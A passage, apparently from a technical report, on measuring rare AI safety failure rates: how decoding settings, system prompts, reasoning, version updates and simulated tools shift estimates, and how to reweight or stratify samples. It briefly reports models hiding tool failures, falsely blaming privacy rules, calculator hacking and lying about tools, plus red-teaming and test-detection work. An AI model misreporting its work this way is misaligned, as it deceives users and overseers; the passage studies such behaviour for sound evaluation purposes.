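Top-p removes the failure entirely here because the refusal alone covers 95% of the probability. Real responses involve hundreds of sampling choices, so the effect is seldom this complete.

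The system prompt acts earlier. The model reads it before the user's message, so it changes π itself. Tools do the same during a response, since the model reads each tool's result before it continues. Writing e for the tool environment, the failure rate becomes

R(D; s, t, e) = Σₓ D(x) · p(x; s, t, e)

where s is the system prompt and t the decoding settings, as before. A rate with no stated s, t and e is therefore incomplete in the same way as a rate with no stated D.

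### Fixing a setting or averaging over it

An evaluator can fix the hidden parameters and report the rate for that one combination. The alternative is to give them a probability distribution H, just as the inputs have one, and average over both:

R(D, H) = Σₓ Σₕ D(x) · H(h | x) · p(x; h)

Here h is one combination of settings, and H(h | x) is how often that combination accompanies input x.

The two treatments can give quite different failure rates. If half of the requests in the example above arrive at T = 0.5 and half at T = 1.5, the average temperature is 1.0, and an evaluator who fixes T at 1.0 reports a failure rate of 0.1%. The average failure rate over the two groups is about 0.5%, five times as high, because the high-temperature group contributes nearly all of the failures.

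People who write unusual system prompts may also attract unusual requests. Suppose 80% of a model's traffic uses a default system prompt and 20% uses a permissive one written for a role-play app. Sensitive requests make up 1% of all traffic. The model fails on 1% of sensitive requests under the default prompt and 10% under the permissive one. Under either prompt, it fails on one ordinary request in 100,000.

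| How the evaluator treats the system prompt | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the default | 11 |
| Fixed at the permissive prompt | 101 |
| Averaged, with sensitive requests spread evenly | 29 |
| Averaged, with half the sensitive requests going to the role-play app | 56 |

Each of the four figures is the correct answer to some question. A company that will use the default prompt needs the first one, and the average would mislead it. A regulator interested in total harm needs the last one, which requires knowing how often each request occurs with each prompt. Multiplying the two separate averages gives the third figure, which is only about half the true total.

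For a consumer product, measuring the failure rate at fixed settings is usually better, because the developer chooses the settings for everyone. For a model sold through an API, a table of rates for several settings is more useful than an average, because each customer can find the row closest to its own product. An average also goes out of date when the mix of customers changes.

### One answer at different temperatures

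The older evidence suggests that temperature matters little. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often each of 56 models complied with 440 unsafe requests, mostly at a temperature of 0.7. Rerunning six open models with greedy decoding changed their compliance rates by between −3 and +5 percentage points, and the average change was under one point. With one response to each of 440 prompts, chance alone can move a rate by about two points, so most of these changes could be noise.

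One reason for the small difference is that greedy decoding turns each prompt's failure probability into a yes or a no. Suppose a model complies 95% of the time with 100 of the 440 requests and 2% of the time with the other 340. Greedy decoding will typically produce compliance on only the 100, a rate of 22.7%, while sampling gives 23.1%. If a model instead complies 2% of the time with every request, greedy decoding gives 0% and sampling gives 2%. The six models that Xie and colleagues reran complied with 18% to 68% of the requests, so most of them readily complied with many requests. Their result is therefore a poor guide to models that fail rarely, which are the ones a developer is about to release.

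Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, reached a different conclusion about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They varied the decoding settings of two small DeepSeek models and found that both became less safe as the temperature rose, while top-p and top-k made no significant difference. In their clearest example, the share of prompts for which all five of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses were safe fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2.

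That measure exaggerates the effect of temperature on a typical response. A model that is always safe on half of the prompts and never safe on the rest passes the five-out-of-five test on 50% of them, while a model that is safe half the time on every prompt has the same average but passes on only about 3%. A higher temperature makes responses more varied, so the five-out-of-five score can fall even when the average holds steady. In the same study's tests at default settings, another of these models was safe in 47.7% of its responses to 60 StrongREJECT prompts, but safe all five times on only 18.3% of the prompts.

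The finding about top-p may also depend on the models. The 7-billion-parameter model responded unsafely to those StrongREJECT prompts about two times in three, so unsafe wordings were among its more likely outputs, and top-p discards only the unlikely ones. Top-p might matter much more for a model that fails once in 1,000 responses, as in the first table.

Jiang and colleagues ran greedy decoding on the full prompt sets and sampling on smaller subsets, so their main results can't show whether sampling produces safer responses. On StrongREJECT, 84.7% of the greedy responses from R1, DeepSeek's largest model, were safe, compared with 93.7% of its sampled responses to a 60-prompt subset. Sampling may appear safer only because those 60 prompts are easier.

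Better-controlled evidence comes from Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They gave 2,650 prompts to seven open models under greedy decoding, recorded which prompts each model refused, and then sampled responses to the same prompts. At a temperature of 2.0, far above the usual defaults, an average of 91.9% of responses to the refused prompts were still refusals, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across models.

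The overall compliance rate could be unchanged even though sampling removed 8% of refusals. Howard and colleagues started with prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so sampling could only remove refusals from that group. The 8% figure leaves out prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding but refused when sampled. The prompts they started with also include harmless ones that the model should have answered, and losing those refusals is an improvement.

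These studies suggest that switching between greedy decoding and a temperature of 0.7 has little effect on the average failure rate of models that often comply, and that higher temperatures have a larger effect. None of them measures how temperature affects failures as rare as one in 100,000, the range that matters for traffic like ChatGPT's. An evaluator should run the model at the product's temperature rather than assume that greedy decoding gives a similar failure rate.

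### Ten thousand answers to the same question

The most striking figures on decoding come from Angell and colleagues, whose 10,000 samples per StrongREJECT question used a temperature of 1.0. The table shows, for all five of their models, the share of questions that drew at least one harmful response:

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
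| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of responses, and the larger number of responses probably accounts for most of the rise. If each response to a question has a 0.02% chance of being harmful, 10,000 responses have an 86% chance of including at least one harmful response.

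The 74% is therefore weak evidence of how temperature affects a single answer. It is consistent with an average failure rate of about one in 13,500, far below the 1.6% under greedy decoding, if 74% of the questions had just one harmful response each among their 10,000. It is also consistent with an average rate of 20%. A fair test of temperature alone would compare one response per question at each setting, averaged over many repetitions.

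Howard and colleagues show the same distinction on a smaller scale. With one response per prompt, an average of 8% of refusals were lost. With ten, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts drew at least one coherent answer, depending on the model. If every prompt had the same 8% chance on each try, about 57% would have drawn one. The gap suggests that the weak refusals are concentrated on a minority of prompts, though part of it may come from incoherent responses, which count as lost refusals in the 8% figure but not as answers in the ten-response figures.

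The number of responses sampled per input can also change which model looks safer, so it is a hidden parameter. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 responses per question, and to more questions beyond that. An evaluator should sample one response per input for a chat product where people read the first reply, and more for a product that shows several replies.

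### What the public corpora record about sampling

An evaluator who resamples a public conversation chooses the settings for the new reply, but the earlier replies in the prefix were generated with the settings used on the original service. Of the two large corpora, only WildChat records those settings for each message. Kireyev reports that the LMSYS website let visitors change temperature and top-p from their defaults of 0.7 and 1.0, but did not record the values they chose. In every group of WildChat conversations that Kireyev studied, at least 99.6% used a temperature and top-p of 1.0.

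WildChat's decoding settings are effectively fixed, so an evaluator can compare a new model with the one that originally answered under the same decoding by running the new model at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0. LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't allow this because visitors could change the settings. A refusal in that corpus might have been generated at temperature zero, and a bizarre reply at the maximum.

The missing values also make it harder to learn H from real users. Users in LMSYS-Chat-1M chose settings, but the corpus doesn't record their choices. WildChat records the values, but they are only the service's defaults. Neither corpus shows what temperatures companies use when they build products on an API.

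Developers' recommended settings are a partial substitute. For the reasoning models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the defaults ranged from a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 to a temperature of 1.0. Comparing each model at its own default suits a buyer who will keep the defaults. A common temperature is better for a researcher who wants to attribute differences in results to the models, though the same temperature may affect two models differently. Some developers don't let users set the temperature. When Xie and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's o1 models, the API fixed it at 1.0, so those models ran at a different setting from most of the others in the ranking.

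### What a system prompt changes

A system prompt can change a compliance rate much more than a small adjustment to temperature can. Xie and colleagues also ran five models with no system prompt, with one asking only for helpfulness, and with one asking for both safety and helpfulness. In another test, they left out the formatting markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, an easy mistake to make when running an open model. The table shows the percentage of unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

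| Model | No system prompt | Helpful prompt | Safety prompt | Markers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22 | 11 | 9 | 22 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35 | 34 | 19 | 33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14 | 10 | 2 | 44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 12 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Gemma-7B | 18 | 15 | 11 | 26 |

The system prompt changes the models' ranking as well as their compliance rates. Gemma-7B complies less often than Llama-3-8B when neither has a system prompt, but more often with either of the two prompts. The study's main ranking mixes prompt conditions because, following common practice, the researchers gave the GPT and Qwen models a one-line system prompt calling them helpful assistants and gave most others none. Part of the gap between a GPT model and a Llama model may therefore come from that line.

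Newer work asks whether such prompts make a model better at recognising unsafe requests or merely readier to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, which told the model, for example, to answer directly, refuse anything harmful, or ask for clarification. They wrote each kind at three levels of clarity. To separate the two effects they used signal detection theory, a method from psychology. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

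d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [ z(H) + z(F) ]

A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means it refuses more of everything.

The kind of system prompt had a modest effect on d′ and a much larger one on c. Averaged over the models, c was 0.553 under prompts that encouraged answering and 0.302 under prompts that encouraged refusal, and it was lower under the refusal prompts for all 13 models. With a d′ of 2.4, roughly typical in the study, a model with the lower c would fail to refuse about 18% of unsafe requests instead of 26%, but would refuse about 7% of safe requests instead of 4%. Clearer instructions also made models refuse more without reliably improving their judgement.

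An evaluator who counts only harmful compliance would record the refusal prompt as a safety gain and miss its downside. The evidence on the newest models is limited, though, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open models. Their measure also counts a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a non-refusal, so the 26% is not a rate of harmful answers.

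A safety instruction can raise the rate of another kind of failure. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) examined four models whose tools sometimes failed to return data. Under a neutral system prompt, the models tended to cover up a failure by claiming that no data existed. With an added instruction to prioritise privacy and data security, all four models more often blamed a privacy or safety rule that didn't apply to the record. The experiment produced only 15 such cases, nine of them involving a medical-records tool, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But a company that adds a privacy line to its prompt after testing can't assume that its old failure rates still hold or that all of them have fallen.

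*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with no system prompt complied with SORRY-Bench requests 17.1% of the time. A prompt asking for psychologically informed refusals lowered that rate without retraining. The rate fell most on requests that used persuasion.

By contrast, *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models misuse long-term memories about a user, found no systematic effect from replacing a system prompt based on ChatGPT's with ones modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. The failure rates moved slightly, in no consistent direction. The comparison used only 50 samples, so if the failure rate is 30% and the samples are independent, it can miss a difference of up to about 18 percentage points. The new prompts were also general-purpose, with the parts unrelated to the test removed. The two findings are therefore compatible, because instructions aimed at the behaviour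 under test tend to change it, while swapping one broad assistant prompt for another may not.

### Reasoning, length limits and what the grader reads

Reasoning models add further settings, such as how long the model thinks. Jiang and colleagues varied this in the DeepSeek models by giving them an empty chain of thought, giving them a very short one, or forcing them to keep thinking. All three made the models safer than the default, and the empty chain of thought worked best. Oddly, both less and more thinking helped, and the researchers offer only hypotheses about why. An evaluator who lowers a model's reasoning effort to save money may therefore be measuring a safer or less safe system than the one people use.

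The measured failure rate also depends on whether the grader reads the reasoning. In the same study's StrongREJECT results, 36.5% of responses had an unsafe final answer, and another 22.4% had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. The failure rate is therefore 36.5% if the grader reads only the answer and 58.9% if it also reads the reasoning. If a product hides the reasoning, the lower figure describes what users see.

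Unsafe responses in that study also tended to be longer than safe ones, so a tight token limit could cut off some responses before they become unsafe. Xie and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens and Howard and colleagues only 128. The shorter limit is probably enough to recognise a refusal but may not be enough to judge how harmful an answer becomes.

### Silent updates, and the API against the product

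A model can change while its name stays the same. Xie and colleagues tested three dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The June 2023 version complied with 27% of their unsafe requests, the November 2023 version with 11%, and the January 2024 version with 16%. A customer who calls a model by an undated name may get a new version without changing any code, so a rate published under that name could be off by a factor of more than two within months.

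Dated versions solve part of this. WildChat records the exact model version, so Kireyev was able to separate conversations from three GPT-4 releases. However, a dated model name doesn't record the developer's system prompt, which can change at any time in a consumer product. Even with access to internal data, Williams and colleagues could not fully separate changes in users' behaviour from OpenAI's prompt updates, and outsiders can't observe either.

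For the same reason, a failure rate measured through an API doesn't describe the consumer product built on the same model. The product adds a system prompt, perhaps memories of past conversations, and often classifiers that block some requests or replies. Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt to fix how its models discussed suicide and self-harm, so an API customer who writes a different prompt would presumably not get the fix.

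Hidden settings can also lead evaluators to underestimate the failure rate. Jiang and colleagues warn that the two models they could access only through an API had external safety filters, so their scores may overstate how safe the models themselves are. A company that later runs a similar model without those filters should expect more failures. Evaluators should state which filters were active, or write "unknown" if they can't tell.

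### Where the 21-fold error came from

Hidden parameters had a large effect on OpenAI's attempt to forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates from GPT-5.2's conversations. Williams and colleagues wanted to know whether the errors came from the old conversations or from the artificial environment in which the new model answered them. After the release they ran a further simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own deployment. In their notation this is 5.4 → 5.4, and the original forecast is 5.4 → 5.2. They could then make three comparisons:

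| Error | Rates compared | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 5.4 → 5.4 and live GPT-5.4 | the surroundings in which the model answers |
| Prefix | 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4 | the conversations |
| Full | 5.4 → 5.2 and live GPT-5.4 | both |

The errors multiply. Writing F for the forecast, S for the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations and L for the live rate,

F / L = (F / S) · (S / L)

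If old conversations make a forecast three times too high and the environment makes it three times too low, the two errors cancel, so the full error is 1x and the forecast looks perfect. Williams and colleagues note that this can happen, so a small full error does not prove that the simulation is faithful.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. The old conversations alone would have caused errors of at most about 2.5x, but the forecast for calculator hacking was 21x too low, so the environment must have contributed at least a factor of eight in that category. Even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the simulation would therefore have found at most about four cases per 100,000, compared with a live rate of about 35.

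The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the simulated responses, which differed from the software serving live traffic. They say they have since fixed this. The paper doesn't identify which difference mattered. A new forecast with the corrected software would test their suspicion.

The environment distorted some categories much more than others. For GPT-5.2, we can similarly use the published tables to compare simulated rates on the model's own conversations with its live rates for nine kinds of disallowed content. All nine agree to within 1.5x. For GPT-5.1, the largest gap among the nine is about 2x, for harassment. Writing something hateful or violent usually requires no tools, so a crude environment may be good enough for those categories, while calculator hacking requires a browser tool. But tools can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-5.4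 forecast for lying about tools was nearly exact.

Even if OpenAI's evaluation detector classifies simulated conversations as real, the simulation can give a badly wrong estimate of a particular failure rate. The detector measures whether a conversation resembles a test, not whether the model's tools behave as they do in the product.

Before forecasting how the next model will behave, a developer can find such problems by running the current model on its own past conversations and comparing the results with live traffic. If a category is off by a factor of ten, the environment is faulty. This check will miss errors that affect only the new model, for instance because it uses a tool in a way the old one didn't.

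### Simulating the tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text, but an agent's behaviour also depends on files, servers and services that have changed since the original session. Rebuilding all of them is often impossible, and connecting an unreleased model to the live versions would risk the harms the evaluation is meant to forecast, such as leaked data or damage to a codebase.

Williams and colleagues addressed this by having a language model play the tools. When the tested agent issues a command, the tool simulator writes the result that the real tool might have returned. They tried it on OpenAI employees' coding sessions with Codex, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

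- the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- the codebase as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of trials without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid they tested helped by itself, and the gains appeared to add up.

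This is encouraging, with some limits. The researchers refined the simulator over eight rounds, alternating between improving it and strengthening the judge. A different kind of judge, or an agent that can probe its surroundings over many steps, might still notice the difference. The first of the aids is also less useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, because the old session then contains no matching results.

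The more relevant test is whether the simulation reproduces failure rates. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own internal sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. The same environment check had exposed the calculator-hacking error in ChatGPT traffic.

A good simulator should reproduce broken tools as well as working ones. The researchers point out that unexpected tool failures often trigger misbehaviour, and that the original session helps the simulator imitate outages and lost connections. If tools fail in 2% of calls and a model covers up one failure in ten, it misleads the user on 0.2% of calls in live use. An evaluator using a simulator whose tools always work would estimate that rate as zero, however many sessions they ran.

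### The settings to report

Readers can't interpret or repeat a failure rate unless the evaluator states the settings behind it. A complete report gives:

- the model's exact dated version, and the dates of the test
- the route of access (API, consumer product or the evaluator's own computers) and any filters on requests or replies
- the temperature, top-p, top-k and maximum response length, with a note of any that the developer fixes or hides
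- the reasoning effort, and whether the grader read the reasoning
- the number of responses per input, and whether the rate is an average or the share of inputs with at least one failure
- the full text of the system prompt, including any persona or stored memories, or a statement that there was none
- the formatting template, for an open model
- the tools available, whether they were live, replayed or simulated, and how often they failed
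- for a replayed deployment, the size of the environment error in each category, measured on a model whose live rates are known
- for a rate averaged over settings, the weight of each setting and whether the weights vary with the type of input

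## Converting a rate from one distribution to another

Evaluators often have a failure rate for one distribution of inputs and need it for another. An auditor may have graded 100,000 WildChat replies and want the rate for a company's customers, or a developer may have tested a model on a much larger share of harmful queries than real users send. If the evaluator can run the model on inputs from the target distribution, that is usually simplest. Otherwise, the evaluator can reweight the existing results or settle for an upper limit on the target rate.

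### Weighting each input

Call the distribution the evaluator sampled from Q and the target distribution D. The target rate is a sum over inputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves it unchanged:

R(D) = Σₓ D(x) · p(x) = Σₓ Q(x) · [ D(x) / Q(x) ] · p(x)

The ratio D(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight w(x), the correction described earlier for rule-based generators. With n inputs drawn from Q, and f equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

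(1/n) · Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · fᵢ

In the opening example, the model fails on one harmful query in 100 and one ordinary query in a million. If 5% of the sampled queries are harmful, the sample's failure rate is about 501 per million, with 500 from harmful queries and 0.95 from ordinary ones. If 0.1% of the target's queries are harmful, each harmful query in the sample gets a weight of 0.1/5, or 0.02, and each ordinary one gets a weight of 99.9/95, or about 1.05. The target's failure rate is therefore 500 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 1.05, or about 11 per million.

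The derivation divides by Q(x), so it works only if every input that can fail in the target could also have appeared in the sample. Suppose 5% of the target's conversations include an attached file and none of the sampled ones do. The target rate is 0.95 times the rate without files plus 0.05 times the rate with files, but the sample provides no information about the rate with files. The weighted estimate therefore leaves out failures in conversations with files.

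Angell and colleagues had to meet the same condition when they reweighted responses, since their altered model had to be able to write anything the original could. As one safeguard, they blended the original model's word probabilities into the altered model's. An evaluator can do the same with inputs by drawing a share α of the test set from the target distribution D. The mixed sampling distribution then gives every input x a probability of at least α · D(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. If 10% of the test set comes from the target, the largest possible weight is 10.

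Reweighting also assumes that p(x) is the same in both settings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the outcome for a given input stays the same, from concept shift, in which the outcome for a given input changes too. Importance weights correct only covariate shift. For example, perfect weights would not have fixed the forecast for GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, because most of the error came from the simulated environment.

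### Estimating the weights with a classifier

When explicit rules generate the inputs, as in Wu and Hilton's experiments, the evaluator can calculate the weights exactly. For natural text, nobody knows D(x) or Q(x). A 50-word message will probably appear once in one corpus and never in the other, so counting occurrences gives a weight of zero or infinity. A language model can assign the message a probability, but the probability that the model writes it may differ from the probability that a user sends it.

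The evaluator needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, and a classifier can estimate that. *Beyond IPS* (2026) uses this approach for advertising logs, where the probability of a given ad impression is unknown under both the old ad-selection system and its proposed replacement. To apply it to prompts, the evaluator pools n_D inputs from the target with n_Q inputs from the sample and trains a classifier to predict where each came from. Let c(x) be the predicted probability that x came from the target. The pool should contain n_D · D(x) copies of x from the target for every n_Q · Q(x) copies from the sample, so for a perfect classifier

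c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = [ n_D · D(x) ] / [ n_Q · Q(x) ]

w(x) = (n_Q / n_D) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

*Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to sound recordings. It trains a logistic regression on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each recording). The paper argues that this is more robust than estimating the two distributions separately. An evaluator could do the same with embeddings of conversation prefixes.

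When the classifier is confident, a small error in its prediction can change the weight a lot. With equal numbers from each source, a prediction of 80% gives a weight of 4, 99% gives 99, and 99.5% gives 199, so a half-point error near 99% can double the weight. *Beyond IPS* notes that a few weights can become very large when the classifier is confident that an impression did not come from the old system.

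Some of that confidence may come from features unrelated to failures. If one corpus strips out phone numbers and the other keeps them, the classifier will learn to spot phone numbers, and the weights will partly correct for a privacy filter. The evaluator should remove such traces before training. The evaluator can also check the weights by applying them to a quantity measurable in both corpora without running the model, such as the share of messages that a moderation tool flags. If the weighted sample doesn't reproduce the target's share, the evaluator should put little trust in its failure rate.

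A simpler option is to weight by broad categories. In Hicke and Tomlinson's labels, creative writing makes up 21.6% of conversations with low-activity WildChat users and 3.5% of those with low-activity Copilot users, so each WildChat creative-writing conversation would get a weight of 0.16 (3.5/21.6). If a model fails 100 times per 100,000 on creative writing and 10 times per 100,000 on everything else, reweighting lowers its overall rate from 29 to 13 per 100,000. This relies on the strong assumption that people on both services ask for similar things within each category, even though wording alone can change p(x) a lot.

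The classifier needs prompts from the target but no responses, so reweighting could help auditors who can't see private traffic. A company could train the classifier and publish a weight for each WildChat conversation, which would let outsiders approximate its traffic without reading any of it. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat forecasts without such weights. Weights might reduce the error in those forecasts, but they can't add kinds of conversation that WildChat lacks.

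### When a few inputs carry the estimate

Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = ( Σᵢ wᵢ )² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², equals the number of prompts tested, n, when all the weights w are equal. Suppose an evaluator tests 100,000 prompts, of which 99,900 have a weight of 0.5 and 100 have a weight of 500. The formula gives about 400, so the weighted estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 400 prompts drawn directly from the target distribution.

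One failure among the 100 heavy prompts would put the estimated target rate at 0.5%, while one failure among the other 99,900 would put it at 0.0005%. If there are no failures, the upper limit for the target rate is about 1.5%, because the heavy prompts represent half of the target and 100 prompts without a failure allow a failure rate of up to 3% in that half. This is 500 times the limit for the sampled distribution. Applying the 3/n limit with n_eff gives 0.75%, which is too low here.

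Evaluators sometimes cap large weights to reduce the estimate's variance, but this brings back part of the original bias. With a cap of 50, the heavy prompts would make up about 9% of the weighted total instead of half. If the model fails on 1% of those prompts and never on others, the true rate is 0.5%, but the capped estimate averages about 0.09%. Evaluators who publish a reweighted rate should also report the effective sample size, the largest weight and any cap.

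### Sampling the harmful queries on purpose

Weights cause less trouble when the evaluator chooses them. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the target's inputs into strata, samples each one separately, and combines the rates according to each stratum's share W of the target:

R(D) = W(harmful) · R(harmful) + W(ordinary) · R(ordinary)

In the opening example, 0.1% of queries are harmful and the true rate is about 11 per million. A uniform sample of 100,000 queries yields 1.1 failures on average, too few for a useful estimate. If the evaluator instead draws 50,000 queries from the harmful stratum, about 500 will fail. The standard deviation of that count is about 22, so the harmful stratum's estimated contribution is 10 per million, give or take about 5%.

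The other 50,000 queries come from the ordinary stratum, where the model fails once in a million. About 95% of the time, none of them will fail. By the 3/n rule, the ordinary failure rate could then be as high as 60 per million, nearly six times the whole estimate. The evaluator knows the contribution of the other 0.1% of traffic very precisely, so almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary traffic.

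| Design (100,000 queries) | Harmful queries tested | Expected failures | Standard error, per million | Limit on the ordinary rate if no ordinary query fails, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 30 |
| Half harmful | 50,000 | 500 | 4.5 | 60 |
| 9% harmful | 9,000 | 90 | 3.5 | 33 |

The last row is close to the best split for this example. The standard rule makes each stratum's sample size proportional to W · √(p(1 − p)), where p is the stratum's failure rate. Here it gives about ten ordinary queries for every harmful one. The rule requires rough estimates of the failure rates beforehand, which a small pilot test or an earlier model's results may provide.

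I calculated the standard errors from the true rates, which an evaluator wouldn't know. Someone who saw 500 harmful failures and no ordinary ones might report 10 per million with a standard error of about 0.5, which would be far too confident. The half-harmful design also gives a looser upper limit on the total rate, about 70 per million, compared with 47 for a uniform sample with a single failure. About 90% of uniform samples would contain two failures or fewer and so give a tighter limit. Extra harmful queries are better for comparing two models on harmful requests, but a developer who wants to guarantee a low overall rate has to test many more ordinary queries.

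Each stratum's share of traffic matters as much as its failure rate. If harmful queries turn out to be 0.2% of traffic, their contribution to the overall failure rate doubles to 20 per million, however many of them the evaluator tested. Any classifier will also misplace some queries. If it misses a tenth of the harmful ones, they end up in the ordinary stratum and double its failure rate from one to two per million. A sample of 50,000 from that stratum would contain about five of the missed queries and would probably show no failures. A curated set can represent the harmful stratum only if its prompts are about as likely to cause failures as the harmful queries people send.

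Grader errors also matter more in the ordinary stratum. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one acceptable response in 100,000. This barely changes a 1% failure rate on harmful queries, but it adds 10 false failures per million ordinary queries and nearly doubles the total. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore proposes estimating the failure rate and the grader's error rates separately in each stratum before combining them. People should read every flagged response from the ordinary stratum, because there will be few.

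Evaluators can make the ordinary stratum more informative by dividing it further. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for categories of user queries that lead models to violate their character specification. The categories are meant to be general enough to occur in real use and specific enough to trigger the violation reliably. They would make good strata, although an evaluator would still need to estimate how common each one is.

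Content moderation teams use a more graded version of the same idea. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that samples items more often if many people see them or if a model scores them as risky. It then weights each item by the inverse of its known chance of selection, so a poor risk score makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. In a simulation with rare violations, this gave clearly narrower confidence intervals than uniform sampling. The system ran daily in production for a year, but the paper does not report the absolute figures.

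Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combines stratification and importance sampling by dividing the data into strata and sampling likely errors more often within each. Under mild conditions, the combination has a lower mean squared error than either method alone, even when the strata and risk scores are imperfect. Marsigli cautions that a badly mismatched sampling distribution may limit the gains. The experiments used ordinary classifiers.

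### A limit that needs only the largest weight

Sometimes an evaluator can't estimate the weights but can defend a maximum for them. If no input is more than k times as likely in the target as in the sampled distribution, then D(x) ≤ k · Q(x) for every x, and

R(D) = Σₓ D(x) · p(x) ≤ k · Σₓ Q(x) · p(x) = k · R(Q)

The target rate is therefore at most k times the sampled rate. If k = 100 and 100,000 samples contain no failures, the upper limit on the sampled rate is 0.003% and the limit on the target rate is 0.3%. At a million queries a day, that limit still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit on the target rate to one failure per million queries would take 300 million samples with no failures.

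The bound is loose if the failures occur on inputs that are no more common in the target, but it can be nearly exact. If the share of harmful queries rises from 0.1% to 5%, k is 50, and the bound is 50 × 11, or 550 per million. The true rate is 501 per million, which is close to the bound because nearly all the failures come from harmful queries.

The value of k is easiest to defend when the evaluator builds it into the sample, because nobody can verify a maximum over all possible messages by inspecting a corpus. Suppose a company draws equal numbers of inputs from ten sources, such as consumer chats, API traffic in several industries and coding sessions. No input can then be more than ten times as likely in any later mix of those sources as in the sample. If 300,000 samples produce no failures, the failure rate for any such mix is at most 0.01%. The company doesn't need to predict the mix,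 but the distribution of inputs within each source must stay the same.

The bound can also allow for exceptions. If a share ε of the target's queries falls outside the condition, the worst case is that the model fails on all of them, so

R(D) ≤ k · R(Q) + ε

If 1% of future traffic could be unlike anything in the sample, the limit in the 100-fold example rises from 0.3% to 1.3%. A larger sample can't bring it below 1%.

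### Extending the trend to more queries

Jones and colleagues address a different conversion, from a small number of queries to a much larger number from the same distribution. The worst query among 100,000 is usually more dangerous than the worst among 1,000, and they found that this increase follows a predictable trend.

They estimate p(x) for each test query and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log( −log p(x) )

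A higher score means a more dangerous query. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises among the highest scores. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Their forecast for the worst of n queries is Q_p(n), the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds.

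A simplified example with two measured points shows how this works. Suppose one test query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 1%. The logarithm of the failure probability has then shrunk by a third, from log(0.001) to log(0.01). On the straight line, every further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by another third:

| One query in n | Failure probability exceeded | Source |
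|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | test |
| 1,000 | 1% | test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts to up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. For misuse, the forecast of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was about 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or roughly 50x, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about 250x. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

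Most of those tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is often tiny and takes little computation to measure. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. The average error was only about 1.5x, and in 75% of cases the forecast correctly predicted whether the worst query's failure probability would exceed 50%. The method therefore seems accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure will probably appear at scale, but not to set a precise limit. Since the fit depends on ten queries, another test set of the same size could give a noticeably different fitted line.

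### Forecasting unseen queries without a trend line

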